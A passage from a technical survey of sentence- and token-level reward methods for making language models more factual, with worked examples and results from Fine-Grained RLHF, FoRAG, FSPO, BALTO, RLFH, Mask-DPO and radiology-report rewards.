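Here $k$ indexes the three reward models, $w_k$ is the model's weight, and $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score it gives segment $j$ of the answer. Reward model $k$ divides the answer into $L_k$ segments, and $T_j^k$ is the position of the last token in segment $j$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)$ equals 1 at that position and 0 everywhere else, so each segment's score is assigned at its last token. The last term is the KL penalty, which applies to every token. PPO then computes advantages from these rewards.

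### One answer scored both ways

Suppose the passages state that Jensen Huang runs NVIDIA, that he co-founded it in California in 1993, and that it designs graphics processors. A model gives the four-sentence answer below. Suppose also that the three reward models make no mistakes, that the completeness model gives the answer 0.2, and that the preference model gives it 0.4. Leaving out the KL penalty, the rewards are:

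| Sentence | Relevance | Factual consistency | Sentence total | Preference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang is the chief executive of NVIDIA. | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.8 | 0 |
| He co-founded the company in 1993 in Texas. | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0 |
| It designs graphics processors. | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.8 | 0 |
| NVIDIA makes graphics chips. | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 | 0.4 |

Completeness adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 at the end, which brings the total to 1.66.

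If the model wrote "California" instead of "Texas", its total would rise by 1.0. Deleting the sentence would raise it by only 0.2 and might lower the completeness score. The sentence-level reward therefore favours correcting the error over removing it. The preference reward would favour the correction only if the preference model could distinguish the two versions.

The weights also have some odd consequences. The fourth sentence repeats the third but still adds 0.2, because the reward for accuracy is larger than the penalty for repetition. Adding a comma can also give a false sentence a positive reward. "He co-founded the company in Texas, in 1993" has two relevant sub-sentences, which add 0.6, and one factual error, which subtracts 0.5, for a total of 0.1. Wu and colleagues don't report a model exploiting this, and PPO subtracts a baseline, so a positive reward doesn't always make a sentence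 more likely. But a sentence-level reward can still let good qualities offset a false statement, as a single preference score does.

### How the trained models compared

Wu and colleagues used their own reward models to score the answers to 948 test questions. The relevance and factual scores are the shares of sub-sentences and sentences in which the models detected no error, averaged over three training runs:

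| | Relevance | Factual consistency | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 |
| Preference training | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 |
| Fine-Grained RLHF | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 |

Preference training closed about half the gap in factual consistency, but it made the answers less relevant. One test question asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. The starting model wrongly answered that Arthur Meighen held office continuously from 1920 to 1926. Both trained models gave the correct dates for his two terms, but the preference-trained model added a sentence about his years as Conservative leader, which the question didn't ask about.

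These scores are biased towards Fine-Grained RLHF because the reward models that graded the answers were also used to train it. Some of its lead could therefore come from over-optimising for those reward models. However, on 200 test questions, human annotators also found fewer factual errors and irrelevant passages in its answers than in those of the preference-trained model. They judged its answer more complete in 19.5% of cases, less complete in 9.5%, and equally complete in the rest.

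The evidence that Fine-Grained RLHF gives better answers overall is weaker. Annotators preferred its answer in 30.5% of cases, preferred the answer from preference training in 24.5%, and called the other 45% ties. That is 61 wins to 49, and if annotators had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. The result doesn't show that people preferred the more accurate model, though it gives no sign that they liked it less.

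### How the three rewards compete

To find out what each reward contributed, Wu and colleagues removed one reward model at a time and trained again. These results come from the development questions:

| | Relevance | Factual consistency | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three rewards | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
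| Without factual consistency | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the model copied large parts of the passages into its answers. An irrelevant but accurate sentence received 0.5 instead of 0.2, and the completeness reward also favoured including more. One question was how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that capsized in 2012. The model's answer described the salvage operation at length and gave the total cost of the disaster twice.

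Without the factual reward, the model answered more directly but less accurately. For example, it said that raising the ship cost about $2 billion, but the passages gave that figure for the whole disaster, including compensation and scrapping. The model's factual score fell below that of the starting model, so rewarding only relevance and completeness increased the number of unsupported statements.

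The model trained without the completeness reward usually wrote concise and accurate answers but left out useful background. On the *Costa Concordia* question, it omitted the accident. It also made a factual error by copying a sentence giving a sister ship's delivery date and changing the ship's name to *Costa Concordia*.

The rewards also competed during training. The relevance score rose quickly for about 250 steps and then declined, while the completeness score first fell and then rose. The factual score increased throughout. Wu and colleagues suggest that relevance and completeness trade off much as precision and recall do, since adding material makes an answer more complete but risks making it less relevant. The three scores eventually levelled off. Wu and colleagues had chosen the weights partly so that all three would improve during training, so this balance did not result automatically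 from using several rewards.

Small changes in the weights affected both the length and the factual score of the answers. With the other two weights fixed, raising the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.4 cut the average answer on the test questions from 99 tokens to 75 and lowered the factual score from 0.816 to 0.760. Lowering the weight to 0.2 lengthened the average answer to 110 tokens and raised the factual score to 0.860. Longer answers were more accurate here because they took more of their wording from the passages, which are the standard for factual consistency. A model that answers from memory has no passages to copy from, and the biographies that Lin and colleagues tested became less accurate as they became longer.

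The pattern did not hold when the relevance reward was removed altogether. The factual score on the development questions was then lower than with all three rewards. One possible reason is that the factual model was not trained on sentences whose only fault was irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, so its predictions may have been less reliable on text with many of these faults.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also found that a factual reward needs a separate check on relevance, even when the policy receives one reward for the whole response. Training on factual precision alone raised precision by 24.7 percentage points and increased the number of supported claims, but the new answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's. When the researchers added a relevance reward, which discouraged the model from adding facts that didn't help to answer the question, the win rate rose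 to 54.4% and precision was still 23.1 points above the original model's.

### Which change made the difference

Fine-Grained RLHF differed from preference training in the unit judged, the place of delivery and the number of qualities. It also used a different kind of human label, and Wu and colleagues tuned the two methods separately, ending with a KL coefficient of 0.3 for Fine-Grained RLHF and 0.2 for preference training. They did not train a model on the same three scores added into one reward at the end of the answer, so their results can't show how much the sentence-level delivery contributed. (Their other experiment varied only how often the reward arrived, but it concerned toxic language.)

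FoRAG allows a closer comparison because all its versions rewarded only factual consistency. Cai and colleagues started from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, already fine-tuned to write long answers, and trained it with each unit of evaluation. GPT-4 then judged whether the answers agreed with the retrieved pages. The table gives results for the reward models that produce one number per unit, with counts calculated from the published shares:

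| Unit that the evaluator judged | Consistent answers in English (of 272) | Consistent answers in Chinese (of 398) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before factual training) | 217 (79.8%) | 262 (65.8%) |
| Whole answer | 231 (84.9%) | 301 (75.6%) |
| Sentence | 239 (87.9%) | 321 (80.7%) |
| Subclaim | 242 (89.0%) | 327 (82.2%) |

Rewarding factual consistency with a single score for the whole answer produced more than half of the total improvement. Scoring each sentence separately added most of the rest, but this changed both the unit being judged and where the reward was given, so the two effects can't be separated. Moving from sentences to subclaims changed only the unit, since both versions gave the reward at the end of each sentence. This increased the number of consistent answers by three in English and six in Chinese.

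The last gain is too small to rely on. In a check of 200 Chinese answers, GPT-4's verdicts on whole answers matched those of human annotators 77% of the time, and two rounds of human annotation matched only 69.5% of the time. Reward models that scored every token did slightly worse than those that scored whole units, in both languages and with every unit of evaluation. Cai and colleagues suggest that the token-level models overfitted because the answers were long.

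The finer rewards did not shorten these answers. The average English answer grew from 424 tokens to 447 with sentence-level evaluation, and the share that GPT-4 rated as helpful stayed at about 96%. However, as in the experiments by Wu and colleagues, the model could draw its facts from a supplied text. The main drawback was longer training, which took 50 hours with sentence-level evaluation and 55.5 with subclaims, instead of 33. Cai and colleagues expected that a reward model that scores all sentences in one pass would remove most of the difference.

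The same experiments show how much the unit of measurement affects a reported error rate. Before any factual training, Cai and colleagues taught the Llama 2 model to plan its answers with an outline, which made its English answers more than twice as long as those of a version fine-tuned on shorter answers. In the longer answers, 97.7% of sentences were consistent, compared with 97.3% in the shorter ones. But only 79.8% of the longer answers were fully consistent, compared with 87.5% of the shorter ones, because a longer answer has more places for an error. A reward based on whole answers would therefore have been lower for the longer style, while a reward averaged over sentences would have been about the same for both.

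More recent evidence on sentence-level training is less favourable. FactAlign, Huang and Chen's method, labels each response as desirable or undesirable according to its F1@100 score, labels each sentence by its factuality, and trains on the sum of the two losses. Amatya and colleagues found that the released model scored 2.7 points higher on F1@100 than the model it started from. But when they trained a small model themselves, it ended 2.6 points below its baseline, where Huang and Chen had reported a gain of 24.8. Their retraining left out the general-domain training data. Huang and Chen had also found no gain without that data, so the published improvement did not come from the sentence-level loss alone.

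Amatya and colleagues also applied FactAlign to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After training, factual precision went from 35.1% to 34.3% on biographies and from 61.8% to 59.8% on other factual prompts. Neither difference was statistically significant. On the other factual prompts, the average number of supported claims per answer fell from 19.9 to 18.1.

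## Which words receive the reward

A sentence's reward affects the model only by making certain words more or less likely. Credit assignment determines which words those are and how much their probabilities change. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the problem as working out which choices caused the reward. In the answer about NVIDIA, choosing the word "Texas" caused the error. How closely training targets that word depends partly on how the sentence rewards relate to a score for the whole answer, and partly on how the training algorithm spreads those rewards over the text.

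### Splitting one score or adding up verdicts

Wu and colleagues used two kinds of sentence-level reward. In their experiment on toxic language, they started from a score for the whole text and gave each sentence the change it made to that score. Let $F_j$ be the score of the text up to the end of sentence $j$, and $F_0$ the score before the answer begins. Sentence $j$ then earns $F_j - F_{j-1}$, and the rewards for $n$ sentences add up to

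$$(F_1-F_0)+(F_2-F_1)+\dots+(F_n-F_{n-1}) = F_n-F_0$$

Each intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these scores cancel. $F_0$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the total ranks answers exactly as the whole-text score does. As long as training doesn't discount later rewards, its goal is unchanged. The only difference is that the reward now shows which sentence changed the score.

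In their question-answering experiment, each sentence instead received its own positive or negative reward. Without weights, these rewards add up to the number of correct sentences minus the number of false ones, so the total depends on how many sentences the answer contains. The table compares the two kinds of reward for an answer with one error. The whole-text score is factual precision, with an empty answer counted as 0.

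| Sentence | Precision so far | Change in precision | Separate verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang is the chief executive of NVIDIA. | 1.00 | +1.00 | +1 |
| He co-founded the company in 1993 in Texas. | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1 |
| It designs graphics processors. | 0.67 | +0.17 | +1 |
| Its headquarters are in Santa Clara. | 0.75 | +0.08 | +1 |
| Total | | 0.75 | 2 |

The last sentence adds only 0.08 to one total but a full point to the other. The two totals can also rank answers differently. Two true sentences have a precision of 1 and a verdict total of 2, while five true sentences and one false one have a precision of 0.83 and a verdict total of 4. Training on the verdict total would favour the longer answer despite its error. (Averaging the verdicts removes this incentive to write more, but can make very short answers attractive.)

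The toxicity experiment is informative because it compared two kinds of reward for the same goal. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, a 2019 model, to write less toxic continuations of prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. The Perspective API, a public toxicity detector, scored the text. One version of the model received a single reward at the end of the text, and the other received the change in toxicity after each sentence. The researchers sampled four continuations of each test prompt and recorded the highest toxicity score. This averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with the sentence rewards. With the sentence rewards, toxicity also fell much faster during training, and the text remained almost as fluent as before. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text, was 9.77, compared with 9.58 for the original model and 11.75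 after training with the single reward.

The two totals differ only by a constant, so the model was learning the same thing in both cases, and the gap reflects how efficiently it learned. But the result is from 2023 and used a small model with continuations of at most 48 tokens. Also, a toxicity detector needs only the text, whereas a factual verifier needs evidence too.

### How PPO and GRPO spread a reward

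A reward given at the end of a sentence can also affect words in earlier sentences. In PPO, a token's advantage combines the rewards that arrive from that token onwards, usually with less weight on more distant ones, and subtracts the value model's prediction. A penalty at the end of the second sentence therefore affects words in the first and second sentences but not the third.

PPO can also divide a single whole-answer reward among individual words if its value model is good enough. *OPPO* (2026) defines a token's ideal advantage as the change it makes to the expected final reward. If the expected reward is 0.9 before the word "Texas" and 0.6 after it, the word's advantage is −0.3. As before, the intermediate terms cancel, so the advantages add up to the final reward minus the reward expected at the start. But the penalty falls on "Texas" only if the value model lowers its estimate as soon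 as that incorrect word appears. Otherwise, the penalty falls on other words.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO, which has no value model, assigns credit between responses but not within them. This is true even when a verifier checks every claim separately, because GRPO combines the verdicts into one number before it computes the advantage.

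Suppose four responses to a prompt contain ten claims each and have precisions of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. The mean is 0.75. The standard deviation is 0.15, using the formula that divides by the number of responses, as *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) does.

| Precision | Advantage of every word | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +1.00 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | +0.33 | 8 | 2 |
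| 0.8 | +0.33 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.5 | −1.67 | 5 | 5 |

Training makes five of the ten false claims more likely because they are in responses with positive advantages. It also makes the five true claims in the last response less likely. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026), a paper on mathematical and scientific reasoning, calls the reinforcement of faulty tokens in successful responses "positive-credit contamination".

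Training can still work because the errors in assigning the reward partly cancel. If the claims are equally long, the average advantage in this group is −0.6 for a false claim and +0.2 for a true one. Across many samples, false claims appear more often in bad answers than in good ones, so their probability tends to fall. This doesn't happen when the model makes the same error every time. If all four responses place NVIDIA's founding in Texas, the advantages on that claim are 1.00, 0.33, 0.33 and −1.67, which add up to zero, so the group provides no net pressure against the claim even though the verifier flagged it four times.

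The mismatch is larger when errors take up little of the text. In a pilot study with Qwen3-8B on financial questions, *BALTO* found that hallucinated tokens made up an average of 2.8% of a response, yet 94.7% of groups of eight responses contained at least one with a hallucination. A penalty on the whole response would fall mostly on words that were not part of any error.

Researchers working on mathematical reasoning have developed several ways to assign credit to smaller parts of an answer. *Know When to Stop* (2026) describes one called VPPO, in which a separate model finds the first incorrect step in a failed solution. Training then rewards everything before that step and penalises everything from it onwards. This suits a proof, where a mistake can invalidate all that follows, but works less well for the NVIDIA answer because it would penalise the true sentence after the error.

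### Does a local signal reduce variance?

The theoretical case for finer credit rests largely on variance, the amount by which an update depends on which responses the model happened to sample. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, analysed a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. (The same work also appeared under the title *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*.) If the model answers correctly with probability $p$, and $g$ is the gradient for a correct answer, then a single sample gives the update $g$ with probability $p$ and no update otherwise. The mean is $pg$ and the variance is

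$$p\|g\|^2-\|pg\|^2=p(1-p)\|g\|^2$$

For a fixed $g$, the formula gives the largest variance at $p = 0.5$ and a variance near zero when correct answers are rare, whereas Li and Ng conclude that the variance is extremely high when $p$ is small. The variance relative to the square of the mean, $(1-p)/p$, does grow as $p$ falls, from 1 at $p = 0.5$ to 99 at $p = 0.01$. At $p = 0.01$, about 92% of groups of eight responses would contain no correct answer, and GRPO would learn nothing from them.

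Verdicts on sentences help here because a response with a wrong final answer can still contain both true and false sentences. But this is mainly a reason to have more verdicts, since adding the average sentence verdict to the reward for the whole response would also break most of the ties.

*BALTO* supports localisation with a theorem about its method, which leaves most tokens out of the update and is described below. Under simplifying assumptions about how the gradients of different tokens are correlated, the theorem guarantees lower variance than a whole-response reward when $4\,\mathbb{E}[(N^-)^2] < T$, where $N^-$ is the number of hallucinated tokens and $T$ is the length of the response. If exactly 2.8% of the tokens in every response were hallucinated, the condition would hold only for responses shorter than about 320 tokens. The method might still reduce variance in longer responses,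 but the theorem doesn't cover them.

During training on RAGTruth, a set of tasks answered from supplied documents, the average gradient size was 0.020 with BALTO's method and between 0.145 and 0.214 with whole-response rewards. The smaller gradients don't establish that the signal is clearer, since multiplying all advantages by a tenth would also shrink them. The training curves are better evidence of efficiency, because on three datasets the share of responses without hallucinations rose faster and ended higher with BALTO's method.

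### Reversing the sign of false sentences

Li and Ng's method, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), keeps GRPO's advantage but changes its sign for some sentences. A verifier compares each sentence of the model's reasoning with supplied Wikipedia passages. It gives the sentence +1 if the passages imply it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The reward for the whole response is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is correct. GRPO computes an advantage $A$ from this reward. Words in supported sentences then receive $+|A|$, words in contradicted sentences receive $-|A|$, and the rest keep $A$.

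If the four responses in the example above all reach the correct final answer, their advantages stay the same, but FSPO now reinforces every true sentence and penalises every false one, including those that contain the error all four share. The size of the change still depends on the rest of the response. A false sentence receives −1.67 in the worst response but −0.33 in the two middle ones. Li and Ng argue that a supported or contradicted sentence always provides a gradient, but by their formula it provides none when $A$ is zero.

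Qwen2.5-7B-Base was trained on 2,000 questions with Wikipedia evidence and 8,000 mathematics problems. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, its share of truthful answers rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. Its accuracy rose from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval-QA and from 65.2% to 89.5% on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. These comparisons are with the model before this training, so they include the effects of all the training.

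Li and Ng also trained a version with the same factual reward but ordinary GRPO advantages. This comparison isolates the effect of localisation, but they report it only as curves. FSPO stays ahead on HaluEval-QA and a mathematics benchmark. But in HaluEval-QA the model chooses which of two given answers is correct, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean the model writes fewer false sentences.

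*BALTO* tested FSPO on written answers, using the same verifier for each method. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B as the percentage of responses with no hallucination, with informativeness in brackets. Informativeness measures whether a response keeps enough of the information in the untrained model's response.

| Training | ConFiQA | RAGTruth | FinLLM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 | 40.4 | 34.6 |
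| GRPO with the share of correct claims | 94.5 (95.2) | 92.0 (73.8) | 91.7 (51.1) |
| FSPO | 94.8 (97.3) | 73.1 (84.9) | 59.4 (82.0) |
| BALTO | 97.5 (96.2) | 98.4 (71.1) | 92.5 (57.9) |

ConFiQA contains questions whose supplied passages conflict with common knowledge, and FinLLM-Eval contains financial questions. On RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval, FSPO produced many more responses with hallucinations than the plain reward for the share of correct claims, although it preserved more information. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, FSPO again did worse on both, by 5.8 and 0.8 points, but did better on ConFiQA by 7.8 points. Reversing the sign for false sentences therefore doesn't reliably produce more error-free answers than a whole-response reward.

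### Penalising only the wrong words

BALTO's own method assigns advantages inside each response, without comparing it with others. A language model extracts the claims, checks them against the supplied document and marks the smallest group of tokens responsible for each error. With $N^-$ such tokens and $N^+$ tokens in fully correct claims, the advantage of token $t$ is

$$A_t=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the token is responsible for an error}\\ N^-/N^+ & \text{if it belongs to a correct claim}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

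If "Texas" is the only wrong token and 20 tokens belong to correct claims, "Texas" receives −1 and each of the 20 receives +0.05. The other tokens in the false claim receive 0. These advantages add up to zero, so a response gains nothing overall from extra correct tokens. A response without errors produces no update.

One variant tested on FinLLM-Eval penalised every token in a false claim instead of only the wrong ones. The share of responses without hallucinations fell from 92.5% to 82.4%, and informativeness fell from 57.9 to 46.8. These losses suggest that it matters which words within a false claim receive the penalty. The comparison nearly isolates the effect of localisation, but penalising more tokens also raises $N^-$, and with it the reward for correct tokens if the formula stays the same.

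Another variant gave every correct token a fixed advantage of +1. This adds up separate verdicts at the token level, so the total grows with the amount of correct text. On FinLLM-Eval, informativeness rose to 77.4, but only 49.6% of responses were free of hallucinations. This variant marked the wrong words as precisely as before, so locating errors is not enough if the rewards for correct text outweigh the penalties.

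### Tracing claims back to the text

BALTO's fixed-advantage variants imitate part of an earlier method, Reinforcement Learning for Hallucination (RLFH), which Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) present in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*. RLFH rewards atomic claims at particular points in the response. Cai and colleagues avoided this because rewritten claims no longer match particular words in the answer. Wen and colleagues match the claims to words in the answer approximately.

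The model being trained verifies its own responses. It splits each response into sentences, extracts claims from each sentence and compares them with retrieved Wikipedia text. It gives each claim one of five labels, from correct to wrong, with separate labels for hedged and unverifiable claims, and rates the claim's informativeness from 1 to 5. Correct claims earn a positive reward and false or unverifiable claims earn a negative one, scaled by informativeness. Each sentence also earns a reward that grows with the logarithm of the total information in its claims, so each additional claim adds less.

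An algorithm places the reward for a claim by finding the longest series of characters that appears in the same order in both the claim and the sentence, allowing gaps. For the claim "Jensen Huang co-founded NVIDIA in Texas" and the sentence "He co-founded the company in 1993 in Texas", the match ends at "Texas", so the penalty goes there. The claim about 1993 can earn a positive reward at "1993" in the same sentence. PPO then spreads each reward backwards as described above.

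Wen and colleagues also tested localisation directly by delivering the same kind of feedback at the end of the response, each sentence, or each claim. They don't specify whether the single end-of-response reward was the sum of the other rewards, but if it was, all three versions had the same goal. The average FActScore covers two question-answering datasets and a set of biographies, while the other columns cover only the biographies.

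| Model and place of reward | Average FActScore | Correct facts | False facts | Prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 0.639 | 17.7 | 12.5 | 84% |
| End of response | 0.647 | 15.9 | 9.3 | 88% |
| End of sentence | 0.669 | 17.1 | 10.8 | 92% |
| End of claim | 0.686 | 17.3 | 11.0 | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 0.638 | 20.9 | 23.1 | 73% |
| End of response | 0.651 | 20.2 | 20.0 | 65% |
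| End of sentence | 0.655 | 19.7 | 18.4 | 64% |
| End of claim | 0.668 | 17.5 | 15.5 | 59% |

Both models' average scores rose with each finer placement of the reward. Moving the reward from the end of the response to the end of each claim added 3.9 points for Llama and 1.7 for Qwen. Llama's increase was several times its gain from training with a single reward. In FoRAG, by contrast, a single score for the whole answer produced more than half of the improvement.

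The fact counts make the result look less favourable. For Llama, the single reward left the fewest false facts on all three datasets, and finer placement of the reward helped mainly by preserving correct facts. For Qwen, finer placement removed more false facts from the biographies, but it also removed correct ones, and the model answered fewer prompts. FActScore doesn't penalise either loss. The study gives no margins of error, so a gain of one or two points could be due to chance.

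### Preference pairs and masks

DPO has no advantages to reassign, but its loss can include or exclude parts of each response. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, included both responses in full. Their method, FactTune, checks atomic claims one by one but uses the results only to decide which of two responses is better. They sampled ten biographies of each person, scored each by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported, and formed every possible pair. DPO then raised the probability of the whole preferred biography, including any false sentences, relative to the rejected one.

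Training without a localised reward greatly reduced false statements by the models of the time. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it cut false statements per biography from 5.2 to 2.0 for Llama-2 7B and raised correct ones from 12.2 to 17.1. On medical questions, false statements fell from 6.8 to 3.5 and correct ones rose from 11.8 to 12.5. Tian and colleagues had used FActScore both to select the training pairs and to count these statements, so they also asked people to check answers from Llama-1 7B before and after the same training. The human-rated accuracy of its biographies rose from 58% to 85%.

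The gain was smaller when Wen and colleagues applied FactTune with DPO to a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The average FActScore rose from 0.639 to 0.645. Their own method reached 0.686, but it also uses a different training algorithm and lets the model learn from fresh responses, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of localisation.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, removed the unwanted sentences from the loss. DPO's log-probability ratio for a response is the sum of the ratios for its sentences. If $\rho(s)$ is the log-ratio for sentence $s$, given the prompt and the sentences before it, the masked loss is

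$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{s\,\in\,\text{true}(y_c)}\rho(s)\;-\;\beta\sum_{s\,\in\,\text{false}(y_r)}\rho(s)\Big)$$

The first sum covers only the true sentences in the chosen response, and the second only the false sentences in the rejected one. Suppose the chosen response has two true sentences and one false one, and the rejected response has one true and two false. Ordinary DPO trains the model towards the false sentence in the chosen response and away from the true sentence in the rejected one. The mask leaves both of these sentences out, so unlike FSPO, it doesn't penalise the false sentence in the chosen response.

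Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without the mask, using the same sentence-level verifier, ANAH-v2, to construct the preference data. This is the cleanest test of localisation among these methods. On 177 test questions, averaged over five repetitions, the results were:

| | True sentences in total | False sentences in total | Share true (ANAH-v2) | Share of facts supported (FActScore) |
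|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 461 | 476 | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| DPO without the mask | 447 | 206 | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| DPO with the mask | 548 | 161 | 77.5% | 25.6% |

The mask reduced false sentences by about a fifth and increased true ones by about the same proportion, as measured by ANAH-v2. But ANAH-v2 had also labelled the training data. The mask added only 2.1 points on FActScore, which was not used in training, and false facts per answer on that measure fell from 19.0 to 18.6. Both measures show an improvement, but its size depends heavily on the verifier.

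The mask also explains only part of Mask-DPO's lead over FactTune. FactTune scored 56.8% on the ANAH-v2 measure, 20.7 points below Mask-DPO. Ordinary DPO, which has no mask, closed 11.6 points of that gap when trained on pairs chosen by ANAH-v2, so Gu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the verifier that selected the pairs. On biographies, Mask-DPO raised the share of supported facts from 30.3% to 39.4%. False facts fell from 31.6 to 15.2 per answer, but correct facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. The biography test has no unmasked version, so it can't show whether the mask contributed to these changes.

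Masking didn't solve the problem Lin and colleagues found with training on facts the model had not learned. When Gu and colleagues used reference documents to write the preferred responses, the share of true sentences fell to 39.4% after masked training, below the model's starting level.

In *FactAlign*, Huang and Chen added a sentence-level loss instead of removing sentences from an existing one. They based it on Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method that is easy to apply to single sentences because it doesn't need paired responses. They treat each sentence as a short response to the prompt and the text before it, and label it desirable only if the evidence supports all its claims. They average the loss over the sentences in a response, so longer responses don't automatically count for more.

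One round of training with only the response-level loss raised the F1@100 of a model with 2 billion parameters from 61.7 to 73.1, but lowered its precision from 77.4% to 73.3%. F1 therefore improved because the model wrote more claims, although a smaller share of them were accurate. Adding the sentence-level loss prevented this drop in precision, giving a precision of 78.4% and an F1@100 of 77.1.

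Removing the sentence-level loss tested more than localisation, because it also took away the sentence verdicts and a term with twice the weight of the response-level loss. Huang and Chen did not train a version that combined the same verdicts into one signal for the whole response. The gain was also not much larger than the effect of an ordinary training setting. Raising the threshold for a desirable response from 0.75 to 0.85 lowered F1 by 3.4 points. They report that the sentence-level loss occasionally made training unstable, and suspect that sentences with factual labels were too rare in the mixed training data to give a steady estimate.

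## How a reward scores clinical entities

The methods described so far use a verifier to decide whether each statement is true. Research on medical reports has mostly used a simpler test. A program lists the findings in the model's report and in a radiologist's report on the same scan, then rewards the model for the overlap. This is a component-level reward, and researchers were training models with it by 2019.

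Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019) argue in *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary* that radiology suits this test because its reports draw on a limited set of findings, whose meaning is less disputable than most claims on the web. Hospitals also write a report for almost every scan, so there are many reference reports. MIMIC-CXR, the largest chest X-ray collection in *Automated Radiology Report Generation*, a review by Sloan, Clatworthy and colleagues (2024), pairs 377,110 images with 227,835 reports.

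Similarity to a radiologist's wording is a poor measure of whether a report is correct. Zhang and colleagues describe a radiologist's summary that reports a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and continuing pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs). They compared two other summaries with it using ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share. A summary that denied the pneumothorax but otherwise kept the radiologist's wording scored 0.77, while a correct paraphrase scored 0.44. A reward for similar wording would therefore favour the false summary.

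### Agreement on labelled conditions

The first clinical rewards used CheXpert, a rule-based program that reads a chest X-ray report and fills in 14 labels. Twelve are for conditions such as pneumonia, one is for support devices such as tubes, and one is for "no finding". The program marks each condition as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned.

Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation*, turned these labels into a reward. If $l_t$ is the label for condition $t$ in the model's report and $l_t^*$ the label in the reference, the reward is

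$$r=\sum_t\ \sum_{s\in\{+,-\}}p(s\mid l_t)\,p(s\mid l_t^*)$$

where $p(s\mid l)$ is the probability that the condition is present ($+$) or absent ($-$) given the label. Liu and colleagues set the probability of presence to 1 for a positive label, 0 for a negative label or no mention, and 0.5 for an uncertain one. Each condition then earns 1 if the reports agree, 0 if they disagree, and 0.5 if either is uncertain.

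Under these settings, saying "no pneumothorax" earns the same reward as not mentioning it. Hedging earns 0.5 whatever the reference says, even if the radiologist was uncertain too. A model that always chose the more likely of "present" and "absent" would earn at least that much on average, so hedging never raises the average reward. Sloan and colleagues cite a finding that 35% of radiology reports contain expressions of uncertainty.

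The reward also discourages mentioning rare conditions. If the model assigns an effusion a probability of 0.4, reporting it earns 0.4 on average and leaving it out earns 0.6. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by reporting only conditions with a probability above 0.5. On MIMIC-CXR, a report with no positive findings would match 82.8% of the labels. Liu and colleagues compared a model trained only on this clinical reward with one trained only on a measure of wording. The clinical reward produced higher accuracy (86.8% against 83.4%) and precision (63.4% against 41.9%) but lower recall (22.7% against 36.0%). The model trained on it made fewer false claims of disease but missed more of the conditions that radiologists had reported. Liu and colleagues attributed the poor recall to the choice of reward.

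Zhang and colleagues used the same labeller for a different task, in which a model reads a report's detailed findings and writes the short summary, called the impression. They labelled each condition as present or absent, and the reward was the share of labels that matched those from the radiologist's summary. They checked each condition separately, but training applied the combined score to every word the model wrote. The baseline was the reward for the summary the model produced when it always chose the most likely next word.

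Factual F1 balances precision and recall for each condition and then averages over conditions. On reports from Stanford's hospital, it rose from 55.9 to 65.9 with the label reward. But a ROUGE-L reward alone raised it to 63.2, so optimising for similar wording achieved most of the improvement. Reports from a Rhode Island hospital showed the same pattern: factual F1 rose from 69.3 to 75.4 with the label reward and to 73.3 with ROUGE-L.

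These scores favour the label reward because the same program computed the reward and graded the summaries. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked two radiologists to compare summaries of 50 Stanford reports by the original model and a new model trained on both rewards. For correctness and completeness, the radiologists preferred the new model's summary in 31% of comparisons and the original model's in 14%. For fluency, they preferred the new model's in 7% and the original model's in 33%. The new model also relied less on the stock phrase that there was no significant change since the last scan, which appeared in 24% of its summaries, compared with 34% of the original model's and 17% of radiologists' summaries.

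Later work often replaced CheXpert with CheXbert, a neural network that assigns the same labels, and reported an F1 score over five common conditions. The labels still covered only the chest, so Chen, Varma and colleagues (2022) could not use them for scans of the head, spine or abdomen in *Toward Expanding the Scope of Radiology Report Summarization to Multiple Anatomies*. Even for the chest, a reward based on these labels ignores the location and size of a finding.

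### Matching entities

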